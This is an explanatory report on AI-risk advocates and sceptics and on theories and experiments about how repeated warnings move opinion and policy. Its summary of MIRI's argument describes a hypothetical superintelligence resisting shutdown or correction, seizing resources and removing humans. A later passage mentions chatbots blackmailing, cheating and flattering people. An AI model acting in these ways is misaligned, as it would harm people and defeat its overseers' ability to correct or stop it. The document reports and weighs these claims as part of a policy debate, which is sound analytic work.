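# Single-issue advocates and AI risk: their influence on policy and public opinion, and their track records

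## Who the single-issue advocates are and what each one claims

A single-issue advocate on AI risk is a person or organisation that publicly argues one central thesis about artificial intelligence, across many venues, to persuade audiences to adopt a particular policy or belief. Some of these advocates warn that AI could end human life. Others argue that this warning is itself harmful because it exaggerates the abilities of a technology with ordinary limits, distracts from harms that people already suffer, or encourages regulation that does more harm than good. The dispute reached a mass audience in 2023, within months of the release of ChatGPT, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Advocates have since made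 their case in books, podcasts, legislative hearings, private briefings and paid videos.

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that their organisation, the British non-profit ControlAI, communicates only about the risk of extinction from artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their reason is that a ban on ASI would require governments to give up economic and military advantages, so officials would face constant pressure to settle for half-measures, and a public with only a vague dislike of AI would let them. They also expect that an average person must see each key message at least seven to ten times to remember it. They plan to brief legislators, approach journalists and buy advertising in several countries at once.

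Individuals work the same way on a smaller scale. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, made his case in a 2025 book and on podcasts such as Clearer Thinking. He said on that podcast that an AI indifferent to people would tend to kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends.

### Researchers, lobbyists and honest brokers

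A researcher reports findings that may contradict what they hoped to find, while an advocate starts from a thesis and looks for people to tell. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, traces the career of Jeffrey Ladish, who has done both. He left the AI company Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. A couple of years later he decided that there was plenty of such research but not enough people to explain it. He has since appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary.

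A company lobbyist's position comes from the employer, unlike an advocate's. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's present problems deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions (Swoboda, Uuk et al., *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). Independent critics hold much the same view. But Clegg's job covered whatever Meta wanted from governments, and a lobbyist can be expected to drop a position once it stops serving the employer.

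The political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for experts in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an essay on the framework of his book *The Honest Broker*. A pure scientist stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers factual questions for a decision-maker, usually as a member of a committee. An issue advocate tries to reduce the choices, often to one, and an honest broker tries to clarify or widen them. In the book's illustration, as retold in *American Scientist*, a visitor asks where to eat. The advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and the broker supplies information on all the restaurants.

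In the book chapter *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) grants issue advocates "a noble role in any democracy". He objects to stealth advocates, who present a political preference as though it were a scientific result. ControlAI and MIRI are open advocates by this standard, since both name the policy they want. An expert who told a parliamentary committee that science requires a moratorium, or that science has ruled out extinction, would be a stealth advocate.

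Single-issue advocates differ slightly from Pielke's issue advocates. An issue advocate in Pielke's sense can take up a dozen causes in turn, and some single-issue advocates have no bill to promote and mainly want to change what people believe.

The boundary is unclear in several places. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the most cited AI scientists alive, and Bengio still publishes research. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and both men signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, organised. It therefore makes sense to classify activities rather than people, so that signing a call for prohibition counts as advocacy and publishing an experiment counts as research, even when the same person does both. The same applies to most of the sceptics, who also have academic careers.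 The investors among them, such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, are closer to lobbyists, because regulation could cost them money.

Some presenters give advocates a platform without sharing their views. Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube, made a paid video with ControlAI, but he told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

### Existential risk, superintelligence and p(doom)

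Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Swoboda and colleagues found that alarmed writers and their critics both use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they propose reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. They also distinguish two ways AI might cause extinction. People might misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen, or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. The best-known advocates of a ban talk mostly about the second.

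Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but campaigners' definitions vary. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. MIRI defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. ControlAI's campaign page describes AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A legislator who wants to ban superintelligence has to choose one of these definitions, because a system that outperformed everyone at cognitive tasks but controlled no factories or weapons could meet FLI's but not ControlAI's.

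Many people in the debate sum up their view as a p(doom), an informal term for the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The published figures are estimates of different things. In *The Problem*, an essay on MIRI's central argument, the institute's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively soon. The essay also quotes Hinton, who said that 10% within twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and who said in April 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%, with no time limit. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, gave a range from 10% to 90%.

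A p(doom) also merges two separate judgements. For extinction through superintelligence,

P(extinction) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction, if someone builds it).

Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century and a 95% chance that it would then kill everyone. Her overall estimate of the risk is 19%. Another person is sure that someone will build it and thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster, so his estimate is 20%. Their similar estimates make them look like allies, but she may feel safe as long as progress is slow, while he will want to spend everything on making the technology safe.

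### The alarmed theses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares make the starkest claim. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." MIRI expects that safe designs exist in principle but thinks that finding them could take several generations of researchers.

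MIRI's argument runs in four steps:

- AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain, and AI systems can help to build their successors.
- Long and difficult tasks reward persistence. Stockfish, a chess program, has no human desires, yet it plays for the win and works round every obstacle. For a much more capable system with an objective in the real world, people who try to switch it off or change its objective are obstacles too.
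- Developers cannot reliably choose the objective. They reward visible behaviour during training and cannot check what goals result. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which shaped humans for reproductive success and left them with a taste for sugar and fat that leads them to junk food.
- Almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore take what humans need to live, or remove them as a threat.

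The argument depends most on its third step, and critics have concentrated on it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that evolution could act on the brain only through the genome, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so its results should be much easier to predict. They also deny that humanity gets only one attempt. They expect many systems of intermediate power between a harmless one and an invincible one, and they think engineers can find and correct the faults in these. The three have a stake in the answer because they work at Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world.

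Their title refers to a broader charge, that the thesis makes no predictions about the systems people can test today. The charge has some merit. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour by current chatbots as weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly whatever lies underneath. Yet they cite episodes of blackmail, cheating and flattery by chatbots in support of their theory. By the rules of probability, if bad behaviour raises confidence in a theory, its absence must lower that confidence at least slightly. MIRI's best reply is that tests of a system with no real chance to seize power reveal little about how a stronger system would behave if it had that chance. If that is right, the decisive test would be to give a system a real chance to seize power, which could be fatal. This would explain why the thesis is hard to check, but it is not a reason to accept it.

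Other organisations start with a policy demand. ControlAI wants an international prohibition on superintelligence, but its requests vary by country. Its *Campaign Statement* for British parliamentarians asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and does not mention a ban, while another version urges Canada to negotiate an international regime that would prohibit superintelligence. FLI led a call for a pause in March 2023 and moved to prohibition in October 2025. It would lift the ban once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The ban as worded would not affect today's AI tools. PauseAI, a protest movement, wants to stop more development, and sooner. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced general systems, until people know how to do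 it safely and under democratic control.

None of these demands depends on a p(doom) of 90%. Someone can put the risk at 5% and support a ban, or put it at 50% and oppose one because they think nobody could enforce it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can control advanced AI. His claim goes further than MIRI's thesis because it rules out future methods of control too, and it is hard to reconcile with FLI's conditions for lifting a prohibition, which presuppose that control is possible. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) add that safety mechanisms may take longer to develop than superintelligence, so a distant arrival date is no reason to delay safety work. They usefully separate denialists, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. They then sort all the objections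 by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presupposes that every objection is mistaken.

### The sceptical theses

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, are sceptical of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Marcus argues that companies oversell them and that they do not reason reliably. LeCun considers them a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because a system that learns from text acquires too poor a model of the physical world. These criticisms concern one technique and leave open the possibility of danger from another. Marcus also sees some cause for concern. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in Wikipedia's article on the book, he calls things "worrying, but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". The case against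 language models has become harder to test as developers combine them with search, software tools and further kinds of training, because those who accept it can credit a system's success to the additions.

The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to the effects of talk about extinction. Gebru has called such talk a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from press articles and find four supposed effects: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and turns legislators' attention to systems that do not exist yet. The distraction hypothesis holds that, through these effects, talk of extinction distracts from bias,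 misinformation and loss of privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the link to investment. They suggest that the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear, and that more investment might fund work on both present and future risks. They add that academics, politicians and civil-society figures signed the CAIS statement alongside the executives. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at FLI, so part of this rebuttal comes from inside the campaign under criticism. The rebuttal also leaves the hypothesis open, because a lack of evidence for an effect is weak evidence against it when few people have looked.

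Warnings about extinction could crowd out other concerns, as the distraction hypothesis claims, whether or not extinction is likely. Critics often combine this hypothesis with the separate claim that extinction is unlikely. In a 2024 interview, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the danger very unlikely and speculative and, in the same answer, said that it takes the focus away from what matters now.

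Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, argue that alarm and regulation are the greater danger. Andreessen reasons that AI will save lives and create wealth, so every delay harms people. Sacks blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of AI, the Inquirer reports, and he has launched a political action committee to spend money on the issue. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump also argue that the AI safety movement holds back American progress and promotes rules that would favour Anthropic. To support the claim that alarm and regulation are the greater danger, its proponents need to estimate the harm that regulation prevents as well as the harm it does.

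Groups that warn about AI risk have a financial motive too. ControlAI sets out its strategy in an appeal for $50 million a year, and PauseAI asks for donations in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the essay that explains its goal. A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

| Thesis | Who holds it | What they ask for | What would count against it |
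|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence from present methods would kill everyone | Yudkowsky, Soares, MIRI | An "off switch" for frontier AI and a worldwide ban | Methods that let developers set and verify a system's goals, and that keep working as systems grow more powerful |
| Governments should prohibit superintelligence | ControlAI, FLI | An international prohibition | Scientific consensus that developers can control it, or proof that a ban is unenforceable |
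| Developers should pause frontier AI | PauseAI | A global halt under a binding treaty | Evidence that safety research needs frontier systems, or that a pause hands the lead to less careful developers |
| Nobody can control advanced AI | Yampolskiy | No superintelligence at all | Lasting control of a system more capable than its overseers |
| Language models are oversold or a dead end | Marcus, LeCun | Distrust of company claims and research on other designs | Language models that master tasks their critics had named in advance as out of reach |
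| Extinction talk hides present harms | Bender, Hanna, Gebru | Attention and regulation for harms that exist now | Experiments and legislative records in which concern about extinction leaves concern about present harms intact |
| Alarm and regulation are the greater danger | Andreessen, Sacks | Few restrictions on developers | Serious harm that a rejected rule would have prevented, or strong growth under strict rules |

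### Influence and credibility

Measuring these campaigns' effect on the public requires separating risk perception, which is how likely and how serious people judge a danger to be, from salience, which is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. Salience can stay low while agreement is high, in which case politicians may have no reason to act. In FLI's own polling, reported by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% of respondents agreed with its call for a prohibition and 5% supported the status quo. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

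The first question about these advocates is whether they change laws or public opinion. Both might have moved as they did without any campaign, because AI products visibly improved over the same years, so answering this requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. The second question is whether anyone should believe the advocates. Their success with an audience doesn't help answer it, and a poor record of past predictions helps less than it seems to. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, written for The Guardian, points out that "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right." Someone who repeatedly debunks such predictions can also be overconfident and inconsistent and still be right.

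## Theories of how a repeated warning changes policy and perceived risk

A repeated warning can make a danger seem more likely to the people who hear it, or it can influence policymaking institutions by keeping a proposal ready until officials want one. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have mostly studied how beliefs about danger spread, while political scientists have studied how an issue gets onto a government's agenda, which can happen without a change in public opinion. Most of these theories grew out of disputes over nuclear power, toxic waste and civil rights. The theories apply as much to warnings that regulation will ruin the AI industry as to warnings of extinction.

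### Repetition and perceived truth

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, gave students lists of sixty plausible trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared on every list. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of those twenty rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new statements stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

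*The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne et al., 2010) is a meta-analysis of 51 studies of whether repeating a statement makes people rate it as truer. Repeated statements scored about half a standard deviation higher than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would outscore a new one in roughly 64 out of 100 random pairings. The increase from a statement's first rating to its rating after repetition was slightly smaller, about 0.4 standard deviations. Most of these experiments used trivia in which the participants had no stake, so the effect could be quite different for a claim as contested as human extinction, and only experiments with AI messages can measure it.

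Each further repetition of a claim adds less to people's belief in it. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, showed people some statements as many as 27 times and found that the second exposure produced the largest gain. ControlAI's rule of seven to ten exposures is about memory, so this finding doesn't contradict it. But a tenth exposure probably increases recall more than belief.

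### Ten voices with one argument

Repetition can also make a view seem more widely held. Weaver and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, found that when one member of a group repeated an opinion, listeners judged it to be more common in the whole group. Someone who has heard one advocate on five podcasts may think a consensus is growing.

Even ten different advocates provide ten pieces of evidence only if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose that n people each estimate a risk, that their estimates all have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

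σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of k fully independent estimates has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With ten voices and r = 0.8, k is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. With r = 0.2, it is about 3.6. Recruiting more people who think alike barely raises k, which can never exceed 1/r. Even a thousand voices with r = 0.8 count as less than 1.25 independent voices. Clemen and Winkler derived this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). If one advocate makes the same argument in ten places, r is 1 and the ten repetitions count as one voice.

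Nobody has measured r for AI advocates, and 0.8 is only an illustration. It is likely to be high within each camp. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book together and worked at the same institute, and Bender has written with both Gebru and Hanna. But a high r requires correlated errors, which agreement alone doesn't show, because independent experts who are all correct also agree. A low effective number makes the number of advocates weaker evidence, but their shared argument could still be good, and a listener has to assess it only once.

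### Availability cascades

Repetition has a larger effect when listeners start to influence each other. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, public discussion of a danger makes it seem more plausible, which produces more discussion.

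A warning spreads partly because people treat other people's beliefs as evidence. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, one resident says that a waste dump is dangerous. A second had doubts but believes it because the first seems to. A third would have dismissed one believer but takes two seriously, and a fourth sees three alarmed neighbours and agrees without further thought. Beliefs spread this way only if most people have little reliable information of their own and differ in how readily they respond to others. If everyone were equally responsive, they would all change their minds at once.

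The other part is reputational. Someone who doubts the danger may endorse the alarm anyway to avoid looking stupid or callous. A newcomer takes the endorsement as sincere and becomes alarmed. Other doubters go quiet, so people with doubts meet fewer others who share them and start to wonder what they have missed. Officials may also overstate their concern in case the danger turns out to be real and someone asks why they did nothing.

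Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a New York State neighbourhood beside an old chemical waste dump. They argue that alarm there in the late 1970s went far beyond the scientific evidence. They call activists who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and they find them on every side. Environmental groups publicise disasters, while companies that want limits on damages publicise absurdly large jury awards. The side with less money can win if it times its campaign well and puts pressure on the right groups.

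Some of the people the theory describes also endorse it. Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls it the most important idea he has come across in twenty years, and introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein's original article is less one-sided. They write that cascades can overcome public apathy about real problems, and can also lead a society to ignore a grave danger. Fear of AI could therefore be justified even if it spread through a cascade, and the belief that AI is harmless could spread in the same way.

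If the reputational part is strong, people should express different views in public and in private, which is why Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls. In AI, people might hide either doubt or fear, since admitting doubt may be awkward at a safety organisation and admitting fear at a company that sells AI. If the informational part is strong, people with first-hand knowledge should change their views least. A small shock could also reverse a consensus built on so little information.

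The theory also suggests that demands spread more easily when people don't see what they would lose. According to Kuran and Sunstein, widely reported evidence about the dangers of X-rays and driving changed behaviour very little because everyone could see what they would lose by giving them up. A ban on superintelligence that leaves existing chatbots alone takes nothing obvious away from the average voter. A halt to all frontier development might delay products that people are waiting for, so support for it should fall faster once they consider the delay.

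### Thresholds and why similar campaigns end differently

People in different countries can react very differently to the same risk, even when the facts and the human psychology are the same. Kuran and Sunstein note that the French widely accept nuclear power while many Americans fear it. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, uses cascades to help explain such differences between nations.

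Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that two almost identical groups can behave differently. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter's example was a riot, but the model fits any yes-or-no decision that depends on what others do.

Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to sign an open letter about AI, and each will sign once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 signs unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the letter would end with one signature because everyone else would be waiting for at least two.

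In general, let F(x) be the share of the group with a threshold of x or less, with thresholds written as shares of the group, and let r(t) be the share who have acted by round t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the original group, F(0.01) is 0.02, so a second person joins. In the altered group, F(0.01) is still 0.01, and nothing more happens.

Granovetter writes that reporters would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by a single person. He also calculated what happens if each crowd is a random sample of 100 from a large population whose thresholds are spread evenly. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody who will start. Another 14% contain one person who will start but nobody who will follow a single person. So about half of all attempts end with one participant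 or none, even though every crowd comes from the same population. A campaign's success or failure is therefore poor evidence of its organisers' skill or of what most people think.

This extreme sensitivity depends partly on Granovetter's assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25. When members followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When members sometimes acted too early or too late by chance, practically every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because a few early joiners were enough to meet the thresholds of members who would otherwise have held back. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable because they had fewer members who might join early by chance. In groups with too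 few willing starters, chance made the outcome harder to predict but success more likely.

If these simulations are a guide, luck should matter more when an advocate is trying to persuade a dozen members of a legislative committee than when trying to persuade a whole electorate. But electorates may be less predictable than the simulations suggest, because people mostly see what their own friends and colleagues do. Granovetter found that when friends had more influence than strangers, the crowd with evenly spread thresholds often stalled at one participant.

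### Social amplification of risk

Cascade theory concentrates on what people learn from each other. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, also examine the institutions that carry the message. They wanted to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause enormous public concern. In their framework, an event produces signals, which "stations" such as scientists, journalists, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends strengthen or weaken as they pass them on.

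At the first stage, when information travels, the framework predicts that heavy coverage can raise concern whatever its content, and that disputes between experts over the facts can do so if the public already fears the hazard. It also predicts more concern when the presentation is dramatic or the words evoke powerful images, as "mushroom cloud" does for nuclear energy. A sceptic who agrees to a televised debate about extinction may therefore leave the audience more worried, even after winning the argument.

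At the second stage, people interpret the information through mental shortcuts and their own values, and political groups take up the issue and recruit around it. People also treat an event as evidence about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that nobody is in control. Places and technologies can acquire a stigma, which leads people to avoid them.

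The consequences then spread to other companies and industries. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Kasperson and colleagues write, radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but regulators tightened rules and opposition to nuclear power grew. Concern may also have spread to chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than a quarter. The equivalent for AI would be an accident at one company that damages trust in all AI companies.

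Society can also weaken signals of risk, as it did for smoking and for radon gas in homes. Whether public concern about AI counts as amplified or weakened depends on the technical estimate it is compared with. Such an estimate exists for low-level radiation, but experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI range from near zero to above 90%, so each camp can accuse the public of overestimating or underestimating the risk, depending on which estimate it accepts. Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a "true" risk that social processes merely distort.

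Later evidence supports the framework but also limits it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk became amplified on the way. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concludes that amplification substantially shapes an event's social and economic effects but is systematically related to the characteristics of the risk. If so, advocates can't make the public fear just anything, and part of their apparent influence comes from the nature of the hazard they chose.

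### Policy windows

Public alarm does not write laws. The political scientist John Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government, who worked mainly on health and transport. He concluded that three streams flow through government largely independently of one another:

- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, because of a crisis, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme.
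- In the policy stream, specialists circulate and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. Proposals survive if they look workable and affordable and fit the values of the people who must approve them.
- In the politics stream, elections, changes of personnel, interest groups and the national mood alter what politicians are willing to do.

A window for new policy occasionally opens, usually because of a crisis or a change of government. Politicians are then receptive, and someone can attach a proposal to a problem. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and reputation in a proposal and wait for a problem it could solve. Supporters of urban mass transit, for example, presented it first as a solution to congestion, then to pollution, and later to the energy shortage. ControlAI is trying to act as a policy entrepreneur by briefing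 legislators on a ban on superintelligence.

In Kingdon's account, repetition "softens up" officials and specialists, so they already know the proposal when a policy window opens. If so, policy should change little for years and then move suddenly, and the advocate's proposal should be on record before the crisis that made it popular. This can happen without a change in public opinion. Donors will therefore be tempted to believe that a campaign with nothing to show after three years is one crisis away from success, when it may instead be wasting its money.

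### Friendlier venues

An advocate who is losing can also look for a different institution to take up the issue. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones (1993) argue that a small group of agencies, legislators and companies often controls an issue for decades, and that this control lasts as long as the public views the issue favourably and no other institution claims authority over it.

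Nuclear power is their best-known case. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission and one joint committee of Congress controlled American policy on civilian nuclear power, and most news coverage presented it as progress. Opponents who failed to persuade these bodies turned to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. New hearings produced critical coverage, which encouraged more institutions to get involved and led to more hearings. The change was well under way before the accident at Three Mile Island.

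The theory predicts long periods of stability and short bursts of change, with the first victories coming where the old coalition has the least control. For AI, these places might be state legislatures, courts or international bodies. Opponents of regulation can also change venue by asking a national government to override local laws. Unlike a change in opinion, a change of venue can have lasting results, because a new agency or legal duty remains after the public loses interest.

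### Radical flanks

Several organisations usually campaign on the same issue, and the most extreme may affect how people see the others. This radical flank effect is positive when an extreme group makes a moderate one look reasonable, and negative when it discredits everyone associated with it. Haines (1984), in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, found a positive effect in the American civil rights movement, where outside donations to moderate groups rose as other parts of the movement became more militant.

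Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this outside AI in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, reported in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, along with another group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect.

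This result counts against the expectation that talk of extinction makes modest regulation more popular. The best-known alarmed advocates make radical demands through ordinary tactics such as books, interviews and meetings with legislators. The experiments suggest that a demand for a worldwide ban would do little to help a group that wants safety testing, though two studies of other movements aren't conclusive.

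In the six experiments of *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that people gave less support to movements that used more extreme forms of protest. The two papers are compatible, because a radical group can lose support for itself while helping moderate groups in the same movement.

Cialdini and colleagues (1975) ran a related experiment, reported in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*, in which one person made a large request and then a smaller one. Students were first asked to work unpaid with young offenders for two years. After refusing, half agreed to a two-hour trip to the zoo, compared with one in six of those who heard only the smaller request. In a second experiment, the larger request did not raise agreement when a different person made the smaller one, which suggests that students agreed in return for the first person's concession.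 An organisation that demands a ban and then settles for binding regulation might benefit in the same way, but a separate group that only ever wanted regulation might not.

Either kind of success could also frustrate the radicals themselves, by making it easier to pass the half-measures that ControlAI wants to avoid.

### Explaining any outcome after the fact

Thresholds and hidden doubts are invisible until people act, so a theorist can always choose values that fit what happened. The theorist can explain a campaign's success by saying that a cascade began or a window opened, and its failure by saying that one threshold was too high or the window stayed shut. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, discusses the problems with such explanations of the Arab Spring uprisings. Kuran and Sunstein concede that small events can greatly affect a cascade and that researchers cannot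 always identify those events afterwards. Granovetter admits that inferring people's thresholds from the order in which they acted is tautological, and Kasperson and colleagues describe their own work as a "fledgling conceptual framework".

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) criticises Sunstein by drawing on cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit the values of one's own group. On this view, a repeated warning should divide the public along cultural lines. But Kuran and Sunstein's theory can also account for a divided public, because it allows for local cascades that spread through one community and no further. Since their theory fits both general alarm and a divided public, it has to be tested in some other way.

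The best reply to the objection is that the theories make different predictions about when a change comes, whom it affects and how it fades. Not all of the theories cover fading, so some entries below are inferences.

| Mechanism | Timing | Audience | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Largest gain at the second exposure | Anyone who has seen the message | Gradual once exposure stops |
| Availability cascade | Slow start, then acceleration as believers accumulate | People with little information of their own | Sudden reversal possible |
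| Social amplification | Follows an event and its coverage | Spreads to related companies and technologies | Stigma can outlast the coverage |
| Policy windows | After a crisis or a change of government | Officials and specialists | The chance goes when the window closes |
| Change of venue | After an issue reaches a new institution | Whoever holds authority there | New rules outlast public attention |
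| Radical flank | After the radical group becomes well known | People who can compare both groups | Ends when the contrast is no longer visible |

Researchers can also test a theory on cases it was not built to fit. Granovetter reports such a test by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 villages and predicted the outcome in the other five. When those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted far better than standard methods, and below that level it did worse. However, nobody could have measured some of the characteristics in advance, so the test was easier than a real forecast.

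Threshold models can also be irrelevant, because people sometimes act alike while hardly influencing each other. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. If concern about AI jumped in the week of a startling product release, including among people who had never heard of the advocates, it would look much more like a shared reaction of this kind than a cascade. Concern that rose first among an advocate's audience and reached their friends some weeks later would look like a cascade. If a legislature adopted wording that a campaign had circulated years before, while public opinion stayed flat, Kingdon's theory would be the most likely explanation.

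## Experiments on how audiences respond to AI warnings

A researcher can test whether a warning about AI changes people's minds by showing it to a randomly chosen group of participants and comparing their answers with those of the rest. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference too large to be luck must come from the warning. A pre-post study, which surveys the same people before and after a message without a comparison group, is cheaper but harder to interpret. People may change an answer because they have had longer to think about the question, or because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to hear. Advocates themselves ran several of the pre-post studies of AI warnings.

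### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

In the largest randomised test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) examined the distraction hypothesis through three online experiments. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and nobody took part twice.

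In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not style. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In May and June they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

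The catastrophic headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in February and 0.25 points higher in June, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The June participants also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, where the rise was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance.

If these headlines distracted people from present harms, they should also have lowered people's ratings of those harms. Hoes and Gilardi measured this in several ways and registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Even if all 69 were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the p-values below include an adjustment for multiple tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

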